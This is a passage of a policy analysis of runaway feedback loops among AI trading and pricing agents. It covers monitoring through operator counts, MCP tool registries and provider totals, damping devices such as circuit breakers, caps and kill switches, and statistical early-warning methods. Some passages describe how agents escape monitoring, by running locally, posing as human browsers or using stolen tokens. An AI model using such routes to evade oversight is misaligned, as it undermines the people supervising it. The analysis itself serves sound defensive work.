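Signatures can't establish how many operators are involved, because one operator can create a hundred agents, each with its own key and valid signature. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack when someone does it to deceive. Some systems use biometric checks to establish that each account belongs to a different person, but software has no body to check and costs almost nothing to copy. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which reviews standards for agents on blockchains, concludes that no current standard guarantees that agents are distinct entities.

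The number of people controlling the agents affects both the diagnosis and the remedy. If 88 agents raise their prices together, a monitor that treats them as independent may infer a strong reaction across the market. But all 88 increases could come from one person's decision, in which case a message to that person could end them.

That number comes from Moltbook. Reid and colleagues cite counts of its agents and human principals that come from *Hacking Moltbook*, a blog post by the cloud security company Wiz. At the end of January 2026, Wiz found that a configuration error had left Moltbook's entire database open. The database contained 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a short script, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was AI or a person posting through a program. Fortune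 (2026) quoted Wiz's conclusion that the site was largely "humans operating fleets of bots".

Wiz's figures reliably describe what was in the database, but they are a poor estimate of how many agents a typical person ran. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, 99.99% of which controlled just one agent. The two counts most likely cover different things. Registering an agent took a single automated request, and a person was supposed to verify it afterwards by email and a post on X. Many of the 1.5 million registered agents were probably never verified or used. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 active agents.

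An X account isn't necessarily a person either. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts, and 31% of them had no followers, which suggests that people had opened some of them just for Moltbook. Of 22,020 agents in the study's first period, 6,823 had names that looked like part of a batch, including 167 variations on "coalition_node". So we can't tell from the public data whether the typical number of agents per person was close to one or much higher.

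The leak also let Wiz read the secret token that each agent used to prove its identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with an agent's valid token could have acted as that agent. A thief could therefore have made a loop appear to involve operators who had nothing to do with it.

### What 177,000 tools reveal

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has made the largest attempt to monitor agents through a shared service. Stein (2026, *How are AI agents used?*) examined tools that connect agents to the outside world through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for doing this. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as reading a calendar or sending a payment.

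Stein searched GitHub, where developers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Removing duplicates and irrelevant entries from 73,338 candidates left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein then used download counts to estimate which tools were popular.

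Tools that act grew from 27% of downloads to 65% in 16 months. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser, rose from 41% of downloads to 50%. The number of servers that could make payments grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so the growth in payment servers isn't evidence of a particular rush towards payments.

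Stein acknowledges the method's limits. Downloads don't measure use, because a developer may install a tool and never run it, or run it a million times. Download data covered only 3,854 of the servers, and the study could not include private tools or most tools that run on remote servers. It also counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server had nine tools for reading bank records and one for sending money, someone who installed it only to send money would still add nine uses to the "reading" total.

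The growth of general-purpose tools is a more lasting problem. A download of a currency-trading tool gives a good idea of what an agent will do, but an agent could use a browser tool to book a train or trade shares. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them. Of the new servers published in February 2026, 62% already showed signs of AI help in their development, up from 6% in January 2025.

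The study is most useful for indicating where runaway loops could form. The Bank of England has worked with the Institute on the monitor, and a sudden rise in payment tools would give the Bank good reason to question firms. But download counts can't show whether one agent's payment triggers another's. Stein suggests that later work on finance should measure agents' share of transactions, how concentrated they are in time, and how closely they move together. Those data would have to come from payment companies and trading venues, since a registry doesn't have them.

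### Agents outside the providers' view

The two booksellers only needed to multiply, so neither had to rent a language model. Operators of more sophisticated agents can also avoid renting one by downloading a model and running it on their own computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no intermediary can monitor an agent that runs locally.

Running an agent at home doesn't always hide it. Wiz found OpenAI access keys in the private messages of Moltbook's agents, so at least some of their owners were customers of a large model company. Cloud companies could notice very large deployments from the computing power they use. Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, at least for risky actions such as large transfers. An agent can get round this by using a site as a person would, and the spread of browser tools makes that easier.

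Chan and colleagues also suggest collecting incident reports from whoever deals with the hidden agent, including other agents. This could work for a scam, where the victim knows that something went wrong. But an agent in a price loop sees only a rival's new price, so it has nothing obvious to report.

### Confidential customers and shared totals

Some businesses choose a model company because it promises not to keep their data. In 2024, Chan and colleagues noted that several cloud companies offered services without logs, though they still checked for abuse as requests arrived. Google's version kept records for 72 hours. A loop that repeats once a minute completes 4,320 rounds in that time, so the records would be ample for spotting it. The fly book's loop completes only three rounds and roughly doubles the price, which isn't alarming for a rare book.

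Instead of keeping its customers' messages, the company could keep a few running totals, such as the number of price changes its agents make each hour and their average size. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each outside party the least detailed information that serves the purpose. A provider can also add a little random noise to its totals so that any one customer's contribution is harder to work out.

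Several providers could then share their totals. If one company's traffic jumps, it may have won customers from a rival, but that wouldn't explain a jump in the combined total. Suppose the noise is typically about 100 requests an hour. A loop among thousands of agents that takes the total from 10,000 requests to 12,000 and then 14,400 would be easy to see. A loop between two booksellers making 20 requests in total would be too small to detect, but this is a reasonable trade because either bookseller could stop it alone.

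Totals can't distinguish a loop from growing interest in a news story, because they don't show who reacted to whom. Someone would have to examine identifiable records to tell them apart. Chan and colleagues would allow this when investigators can show a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves, but meeting either condition could take longer than a fast loop lasts.

Competition law can be a problem if the customers are rivals. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data to help them raise rents. A provider that only looks for instability does something quite different. But if it told two sellers that their agents were following each other, each would learn something about the other's pricing rule. It would be safer to warn each seller only about its own agent's behaviour, or to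 send the details to a regulator.

### Who would want to look, and who would gain power

Model companies commonly charge by the amount of text they process, and payment networks by the transaction, so both earn money from a loop among their customers until it causes a scandal. Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to hesitate before letting users restrict profitable activity, and compare them with social media companies, which have not given users fine control over sensational content. Reporting an incident can also damage a company's reputation. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, would make companies less afraid of that damage, though Chan and colleagues think government action will probably be needed to hold them accountable.

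Payment companies do look hard for fraud, because US law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges and somebody in the payment chain then has to absorb the cost. A loop among honest customers creates no such cost. Paying a specialist to certify that providers are watching might not help much either. TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites and often did not carry out the checks it advertised. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman that found certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

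Watching closely would give providers a great deal of power. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If websites accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have to use those agents even when they worked badly in their language or logged far too much. Free, open tools for adding identifiers would reduce the pressure to use approved companies' agents. The non-profit Let's Encrypt did something similar by giving away the certificates that secure websites need. Websites could also require identifiers only for the riskiest services, and start with businesses rather than private individuals.

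Those measures protect people's privacy but don't limit what else providers can do to them. A model company might well stop a market from falling by pausing every agent that was using its model to sell. But it would also be deciding which investors could sell, and its own customers would be stuck while other agents kept selling.

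## The view that loops should be damped rather than watched for

Watching for a loop helps only if someone recognises it in time to act. In the flash crash of May 2010, an exchange's software paused trading within milliseconds, while regulators took nearly five months to explain the crash. Supporters of damping therefore want safeguards that work whether or not anyone notices a loop. These would be built into the environment where agents interact, and would keep gain below one, so that each reaction is smaller than the one before, or at least cap the damage. A price limit, for example, can stop a loop even if nobody has worked out its cause.

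People don't always act, even when the danger is obvious. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when an escalator trapped a man who had fallen. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reports of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody had stopped the system.

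In financial markets, damping became official policy after the crash of October 1987. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that investors had placed $60–90 billion under formulas that sold shares as prices fell. A presidential task force recommended circuit breakers, and US exchanges adopted them in 1988. For AI agents, Tomašev and colleagues want markets to "impose systemic friction", and Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory delays before transactions.

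### What each device does to a loop

Lowering the gain is useful even when the gain is already below one. If each round's response is g times the previous one, an initial fall of 1% grows to a total of 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) percent. Lowering the gain from 0.95 to 0.8 therefore reduces the total fall from 20% to 5%.

A fixed price limit reduces the gain to zero once the price reaches it. But many limits move with the market, and these restrict only how fast the price can change. A rule that a price may not rise more than 5% above its level five minutes earlier still lets it rise by 80% in an hour. A trading halt stops the loop for a while, but the loop can resume if the agents' rules are the same and no new buyers or sellers have arrived.

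Capping how often each agent may act slows the loop but doesn't change the gain per round. With the fly book's gain of about 1.27, a loop that repeats every second multiplies a disturbance more than a million times in a minute. If each agent can act only once a minute, the disturbance grows by 27% in that time. A spending cap instead limits the total damage. A hundred agents that may each spend $10,000 a day can't spend more than $1 million a day between them, however strongly they react to one another. A spending cap wouldn't have helped with the fly book, since neither bookseller's software spent any money. Both kinds of cap need to apply to operators as well as agents, or an operator can avoid them by creating more agents.

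Tomašev and colleagues suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents, though they note it has risks. An agent that pays to react will ignore changes too small to be worth the cost. This could prevent some loops from starting but would do little once price movements were much larger than the tax.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed trading in batches. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them all at a single price. Their main aim was to end the race to be first, in which traders spent heavily on speed to take the same money from one another. They had studied brief price gaps between E-mini futures and the matching SPY fund. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical gap's duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from exploiting one hardly changed.

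Batches also limit how often a loop can repeat, and they let slower buyers take part in each round. But batches a tenth of a second apart still allow ten rounds a second, and a gain of 1.27 per round would multiply a disturbance more than tenfold in that second. A person would need minutes between batches to intervene, and many traders would object to waiting that long for a price. Taiwan's stock exchange ran an auction every five seconds until 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

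Staggered execution spreads each large trade over time. This helps agents that sell when volatility rises, because measures of volatility square each day's price change, so five daily falls of 1% add a fifth as much to the measure as one fall of 5%. It helps agents that sell after a certain total loss less, because the price still falls by about 5% unless new buyers arrive in the meantime.

Variety among agents damps a loop by spreading out the points at which they react. Suppose that sales by a hundred agents would together lower a price by 6%. If they all sell once the price has fallen 10%, a tiny movement past that point causes the whole 6% drop. If their trigger points are spread evenly between 5% and 15%, each 1% fall in that range triggers ten agents, who lower the price by another 0.6%. The selling dies out because the gain is only 0.6, so each fall causes a smaller one.

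### Automated wealth managers that sell together

Kohli, an independent researcher, tested several of these devices in a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' savings. Each trading day, an agent forms a view of 20 large US shares, checks its client's risk, and then trades. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve their holdings when a client's savings fall 15% below their previous peak. The agents' combined trades move prices, which affect the next day's risk checks. The rest of each price movement comes from real share returns between 1990 and 2022.

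The main measure is the tail loss. Over five days, the agents push the market down by more than this amount only 1% of the time. The tail loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client once a month on a staggered schedule.

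One company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and Kohli calculates that at this concentration the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors. The tail loss still did not rise with concentration, because an agent usually pays for one share by selling another. Agents with the same views therefore crowd into the same shares without selling the market as a whole. Concentration did matter when one company's model received false information. An error at a company serving 80% of agents pushed the market down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for an error at one of ten equal companies.

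The table shows how each measure changed the tail loss when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Measure | Change in tail loss | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model companies | No measurable change | None measurable |
| More personalised views | +3% to +6% | Clients better off |
| Random noise in each agent's views | 0 to +12% | Much more trading, and clients worse off by up to 2.3 percentage points a year |
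| Trades spread over five or ten days | −24% or −36% | Lower trading costs |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −43% to −52% | None measurable |
| A cap on agents' trading when their combined orders are large | −27% to −59% | Cap in force on 10% to 54% of days |
| Five-day trades, varied settings and a cap together | −63% | Cap in force on 0.7% of days |

The last row is the best evidence for damping. Once the agents traded more slowly and reacted at different points, the cap was hardly ever needed. The reduction stayed between 59% and 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

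The best device depended on the rule the agents followed. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65% and spreading trades cut it by 19%. When every agent instead sold after a large loss, spreading trades cut the tail loss by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli's simpler theory, like the arithmetic of squared price changes above, had suggested that spreading trades would help most with volatility targets. In the full model, though, agents with those targets reacted mainly to volatility they had not caused, which slower selling could not reduce.

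These results are better evidence about herding than about runaway loops. Kohli assumes that selling affects prices in proportion to the square root of the amount waiting for buyers, so feedback weakens as a sell-off grows. When he made the effect proportional to the amount itself and gave every agent a risk rule, the tail loss reached 10.5% at a 20% market share, but the estimated gain was still only 0.06. Kohli's index for predicting the tail loss also worked just as well without its term for the gain. The devices mostly reduced the agents' shared response to volatility, and the simulation provides little evidence of how they would perform with a gain above one.

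The simulation also runs in one-day steps, so it leaves out loops that last seconds. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and no other investors buy shares that have become cheap or sell early because they expect the agents to sell. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market made the fall 8.6 percentage points deeper, or about 2.5 points deeper with the three measures combined. The 2.5-point figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

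### A halt that uses only totals

A cap on agents' combined trading requires someone to know the total, and competing firms don't want to share their clients' trades. Kohli's solution uses only sums. If 1,000 agents each decide independently whether to buy or sell one unit, most of the trades cancel, and the total is typically about 32 units in one direction (the square root of 1,000). If they all make the same trade, the total is 1,000. Dividing the square of the number of agents by the average squared total gives the effective number of independent decision-makers, which is 1,000 in the first case and one in the second.

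Each firm would total its clients' trades and disguise the figure with random numbers that cancel when all the firms' figures are combined. For example, one firm might add 700 while another subtracts 700. The system would also add a little noise to the combined total to protect individual clients. If the total passed 20% of the day's normal trading volume, every firm would receive a signal to hold its agents to a share of a 10% limit.

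With a million or more clients, this private version reduced the tail loss by about 41%, as much as a version using exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days, and the tail loss fell by only 24%. Like a provider's totals, these sums don't show whether there is a loop or a shared reaction to news, but a cap can be applied without knowing which it is. Firms must report honestly for the cap to work, and it covers only those that take part.

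### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would stop it for the day.

The index fell 5% soon after lunch on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and its loss reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening, and the loss reached 7% within about two minutes of the restart. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had a "magnet effect", because some investors sold early as the index approached the limit.

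An investor who expects the market to close has a reason to sell while it is still open. Suppose the gain is normally 0.7, but fear of a closure raises it by 0.5, to 1.2, when the index is within two points of the limit that triggers one. A fall that would have faded then accelerates until the market closes. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with a formal model. In their model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't adjust their holdings during a closure, so they sell beforehand, which makes the closure more likely.

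China's rule was particularly vulnerable because its two limits were close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop investors from selling for the rest of the day. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes after falls of 7% and 13%, and close for the day after a fall of 20%.

However, the speed of the final falls doesn't prove a magnet effect. Sell orders could have accumulated during each halt for other reasons, such as the weakening yuan and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The following Monday, with no circuit breaker in force, the CSI 300 fell another 5%. A proper test would compare these days with equally bad days without a circuit breaker, and two closures in one week are too few for that.

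Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A 2003 study by David Cho and colleagues found that prices on Taiwan's exchange accelerated towards their upper daily limits, but found only weak evidence of the same effect at lower limits. In Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of a long closure, a 2007 study by David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect. US shares fell by 7% on four days in March 2020, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes, then resumed without the fall reaching 13%. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rule. A short halt well before any closure seems much safer than China's design.

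Halts can also cause problems without any rush to sell. On 24 August 2015, limits on individual US securities triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying one and selling the other. With many of the shares paused, they couldn't do this reliably, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

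### A kill switch for AI trading

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She raised this as a question for the Bank of England's simulation work and did not propose a design. That September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks agents currently play a limited role in the most important financial functions, but wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

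The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among some of the Bank's own advisers, from banks, technology companies and universities. They thought that agents might make decisions too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. Some also worried that switching off one system could block payments across the financial system. Others asked whether AI trading poses any risks that older trading algorithms do not.

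A switch for AI alone would need a way to identify AI orders. European rules require firms to record which algorithm was responsible for an order, but the record doesn't show whether that algorithm is a language model or a simple formula. A switch for all algorithms would be easier to define, but in many markets it would remove most of the buyers as well as the sellers. Slowing agents down or capping their net sales would be less drastic, because the agents could still buy.

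Stopping the underlying models would be cruder still. Perez describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to the public one returned on 1 July. A financial regulator that relied on model companies to shut off trading agents could face a similar problem, because most of those companies probably can't reliably separate the agents from their other customers.

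### Halting several platforms at once

A halt on one platform may move the activity elsewhere. In the earlier example of a share traded on two exchanges, halting one left a gain of 0.7 on the other, but only if sellers on the halted exchange did not move to the open one. If enough of them moved, the gain on the open exchange could rise above one.

Reid and colleagues consider this problem for agents that share marketplaces, identity services and model registries. They think the necessary parts are well understood. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, registries know how to withdraw a faulty release, and cybersecurity teams have procedures for responding to incidents together. But no standards body has brought the operators of these services together to agree on who would stop what, and it remains unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt.

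Legal risk could easily determine whether anyone pauses the agents. Stock exchanges have some protection because halting trades is part of their regulatory role. In 2005, for instance, a US appeals court held that Nasdaq was immune from a trader's lawsuit over its handling of suspended and cancelled trades. An ordinary marketplace has no such role. Its customer contracts could give it the right to pause agents, but they would not cover losses on other platforms. If competing platforms agreed to shut out certain agents, they might also have to defend the agreement under competition law.

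Legislation has not filled this gap. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI, from the US, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again. He proposes emergency authority to order infrastructure-level halts and a duty to keep a working way to stop agents at every site where that is possible.

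### Who sets the limits

Someone has to choose each limit, which Reid and colleagues acknowledge is difficult even for a cap on a single agent. The choice may require the same measurements that supporters of damping hoped to avoid. If a marketplace makes sellers reduce their price reactions by a fifth, a gain of 1.2 falls to 0.96. But if the sellers' software later becomes responsive enough to raise the undamped gain to 1.3, the rule lowers it only to 1.04, and the loop can run away again.

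Damping devices differ greatly in how much watching they need. A fixed price ceiling or a batch interval works without anyone watching the market day to day. Kohli's cap needs a running total, but nobody has to interpret it. Tomašev and colleagues' circuit breakers rely on continuous monitoring, so they are largely a faster way to respond to the problems that monitoring reveals.

Limits also become outdated. In 1988, US exchanges agreed to halt trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, then about 12%. They later raised the limits to 350 points for a half-hour halt and 550 for a longer one. But by 27 October 1997, share prices had risen so much that a fall of only about 7% reached the 550-point limit and closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. That mistake was easy to spot because prices are public, but an outdated limit on how strongly agents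 may react would be much harder to notice.

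## Can a runaway loop be recognised in time?

Anyone watching for runaway loops needs a signal that appears while the loop is still small, is right often enough for people to trust it, and leaves them time to act. Whether such a signal exists is partly a statistical question, and most of the evidence comes from financial markets, which keep the best records.

### Events that trigger events

The Hawkes process is a standard model of activity that feeds on itself. Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971, and seismologists use a version of it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each event makes further events more likely for a while. The intensity λ(t), which is the expected number of events per unit of time, is

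λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The background rate μ covers events that come from outside, such as trades prompted by news. Each past event adds a boost that starts at nβ and fades. The time 1/β is the memory time, roughly how long an event goes on triggering others. The total area under each boost is n, so one event directly triggers n more on average. This number is the branching ratio.

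One outside event triggers n events, which trigger n² more, and so on. As with gain, the total is 1/(1 − n) when n is below one. If n is 0.5, 100 outside events produce 200 events in all. If n is 0.9, they produce 1,000, and nine-tenths of the activity is feedback. If n is above one, the sum has no limit, and activity grows until something lowers n.

The branching ratio is closely related to gain, but it counts events and ignores their size and direction. A price that repeatedly moves up and down by a cent can have a high branching ratio without rising or falling much overall.

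### Estimates for S&P 500 futures

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. Their events were about 24 million changes, from 1998 to 2010, in the mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and sell. They estimated n separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The estimate was around 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. When they scattered each day's events at random through the same day, the estimates were far lower, so busier trading alone did not explain the rise.

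They also compared two days in 2010. On 27 April, shares fell after Standard & Poor's cut Greece's credit rating, and n stayed in its normal range. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May, the day of the flash crash, trading activity had risen at a similar rate, but n was already above its 95% quantile, which only one reading in 20 exceeds. It later peaked at 0.95. The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:41, so the warning would have come about 11 minutes earlier.

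That is encouraging, but about four readings a day would by definition set off an alarm at this level, given a new reading every five minutes over a trading day of six and three-quarter hours. Filimonov and Sornette also chose the two days knowing how each had turned out.

A more basic problem is that changes in outside activity can look like feedback. In a Hawkes process with a constant background, the variance of the number of events in a long window is about 1/(1 − n)² times the mean. A market with no feedback might average 100 events in quiet hours and 400 in busy hours, with an overall mean of 250 and a variance of about 22,750, or 91 times the mean. An analyst who assumed a constant background would conclude that n was about 0.9, when it is zero.

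Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, demonstrated this effect in simulations, where a mixture of calm and busy periods without feedback gave estimates close to one. They used this result to dispute the conclusion of Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud that markets had operated at or near n = 1 for decades. Outside finance, *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) warns of the same bias and notes that it has misled earthquake researchers.

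Filimonov and Sornette stood by their own figures, since the background changes little within half an hour. But short windows leave out earlier events that are still triggering new ones, so they make n look too low. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) argues that any such measure has to take the time scale into account. If competent researchers can get 0.75 or 1 for the same market, a supervisor can't sensibly set an alarm at a fixed value of n. It is more reasonable to look for a sudden change in n, measured the same way each time.

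### Catching a spell above one

Many methods assume that n stays below one, which rules out a runaway loop from the start. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, dropped that assumption and simulated records in which n was normally 0.65 but rose to 1.35 for eight memory times. A conventional fit with a single value of n typically gave 0.96. An analyst would have inferred that the market was always close to a runaway loop, when it had been calm apart from one runaway spell.

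Sornette's method estimates which earlier event probably triggered each later one, then looks for a spell in which each event directly triggered more than one other on average. When he specified where to look, the method detected 88% of spells lasting eight memory times, but only 19% of equally strong spells lasting two. When he didn't specify where to look, it detected 79% of the eight-memory-time spells, or 65% if it also had to estimate the memory time.

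The method was also fairly good at telling feedback from outside causes. It wrongly flagged a fivefold surge in outside events as a runaway loop in 2.5% of records. Adding "outside surge" as a possible explanation cut that to 0.5%, but the method then missed more of the real runaway spells. The results depended heavily on the memory time. When Sornette set this at twice its true value, the method flagged about a third of outside surges as runaway loops.

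His results imply that the analyst must see the offspring of about 5n/(n − 1)² events to have an even chance of detection. The table converts this number of events into rounds of a loop that grows at its average rate, starting from a round of 10 or 100 events.

| Branching ratio | Events needed | Rounds, starting from 10 | Growth by then | Rounds, starting from 100 | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
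| 1.05 | about 2,130 | 51 | 12-fold | 15 | 2.1-fold |
| 1.2 | about 150 | 8 | 4.3-fold | 2 | 1.4-fold |
| 1.5 | about 30 | 3 | 3.4-fold | 1 | 1.5-fold |

Busy markets are therefore much better places to look for a runaway loop, because an analyst can collect the evidence there before the loop has grown far. The table's figures are optimistic because they are for an analyst who knows when the loop began and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

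Every method also faces an unavoidable delay, because nobody can count an event's offspring until they appear. Sornette illustrated this with the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. On average, 12.6 days passed between one patient's first symptoms and those of the people they infected. In hindsight, patients who fell ill between 17 and 27 May infected nearly four others each, while those who fell ill from 28 May infected almost nobody. Someone analysing the cases as they arrived could not have established that there was a runaway phase until 1 June, four days after it had ended, or confirmed that it was over until 11 June.

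A delay of about one round is tolerable when a round takes a day, as with the fly book, but if a round takes a second, only a machine could act on the warning.

### The dispute over VPIN

VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, is the best-known attempt at a real-time warning. It measures the imbalance between buying and selling. Market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, tend to lose money when they trade with better-informed traders. If market makers withdraw, prices can move sharply.

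To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume and estimates how much of each bucket was initiated by buyers and how much by sellers. The analyst then takes the gap between the two as a share of the bucket's volume and averages it over about the last 50 buckets. For a bucket of 40,000 contracts, with 26,000 initiated by buyers and 14,000 by sellers, that share is 0.3.

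Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, argued that VPIN had shown the danger in the hours and days before the crash. They compared its level on 6 May with its past readings and reported that it entered the top 10% by 11:55 a.m. and the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30, two minutes before the large selling program started, it had supposedly reached its highest level ever. In a later paper, *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, they presented VPIN as a useful indicator of short-term volatility more generally.

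Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rebuilt the measure from CME's transaction records, starting in January 2008. They found the same climb during the day, but VPIN reached its all-time high only after the crash. Just before the crash it stood at about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 (4.3%) of the earlier days.

They also found that VPIN did not help to predict volatility for someone who already knew the trading volume. They traced this to the original method, which labelled all the trades in a minute as buying if the price had risen and as selling if it had fallen. Suppose the price rises and falls in alternate minutes. If a bucket takes ten minutes to fill, five minutes of "buying" cancel five of "selling", and the imbalance is near zero. If heavy trading fills the bucket in one minute, it counts as entirely one-sided, even if the real mix of orders is the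 same. VPIN therefore rises with trading volume, which anyone can observe directly.

In a rejoinder with the same title, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) complained that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". They had by then changed how they classified trades, and they maintained that VPIN had been above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) disagreed in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, which circulated before the journal printed the exchange. They calculated that the newer version of VPIN was only at its 79% level an hour before the crash and had been higher on 189 earlier days.

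They also pointed out that percentages of readings can mislead. VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so 1% of them is one every two days on average, though they tend to cluster. By Andersen and Bondarenko's figures, the newer version reached its 99% level on about 3% of days and its 90% level on about 16%. Easley and colleagues had once illustrated a rule that would halt trading at the 90% level, which would have stopped the market on roughly one trading day in six.

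I find the critics more convincing, because they compared VPIN with simpler measures and its inventors mostly did not. But both sides argued largely about one afternoon. Abad, Massot and Pascual (2017), in *Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers*, ran a much larger test, on 6,740 trading halts in 45 Spanish shares over 12 years. Depending on the settings, only 4.5% to 9.9% of the halts fell within periods VPIN had flagged as dangerous. High readings were rarely followed by unusual difficulty in trading.

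Some of those misses are excusable. More than half of the halts occurred because a price had jumped too far from the previous trade, which one large order can cause when few others are waiting. Many of these halts could not have been predicted from any record of past trading. The false alarms are harder to excuse, and Abad and colleagues warned that halts triggered by VPIN could disrupt normal trading for no apparent benefit. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) still says that VPIN's inventors dispute the critics' reading.

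### Slow recovery as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists often use a more general early-warning indicator, rising autocorrelation. This is the correlation between a measurement and the one before it. Suppose a price's distance from its normal level follows

xₜ₊₁ = g·xₜ + noise,

where g is the gain. The autocorrelation between successive values is then g itself. A disturbance halves in one round if g is 0.5, in between six and seven if g is 0.9, and in about 14 if g is 0.95. A system that takes longer and longer to recover from small shocks may therefore be approaching the point at which it stops recovering.

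This works only if g approaches 1 gradually. Suppose an analyst estimates g from the last 100 rounds, and g has been steady at 0.7 before climbing to 1 over 15 rounds. When the loop becomes unstable, 85 of the 100 rounds are from before the climb, so the average g in the window is only about 0.72. The estimate has a standard error of about √((1 − g²)/100), or 0.07, so a rise of 0.02 is too small to detect. A shorter window would react faster but give a noisier estimate, with a standard error of about 0.16 for 20 rounds.

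A sudden change comes without warning. The fly book's gain was about 1.27 from the first day that both pricing rules were running, so there was never a period of slowing recovery. An update to a widely used model could raise the gain of many loops just as suddenly. Autocorrelation can also rise for harmless reasons, for example because outside shocks have become more persistent.

Even a slow approach to the runaway threshold is hard to measure once the loop is close to it. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) proves a limit on how well any method can estimate the distance between n and one in a Hawkes process. The limit depends on N(1 − n)², where N is the number of events. With a million events and an estimate of 0.999, this quantity is one, which is too small for an analyst to reliably tell 0.999 from 0.998. Yet activity is 1,000 times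 the outside input at 0.999 and 500 times at 0.998. Herrera-Marín notes that autoregressions, which include the equation above, have a similar limit when g is close to one.

This matters less than it may seem for an early warning, because an operator who knew only that n was above 0.99 would have enough reason to slow things down. But an indicator can't be expected to show how much time is left before the loop runs away.

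### How false alarms add up

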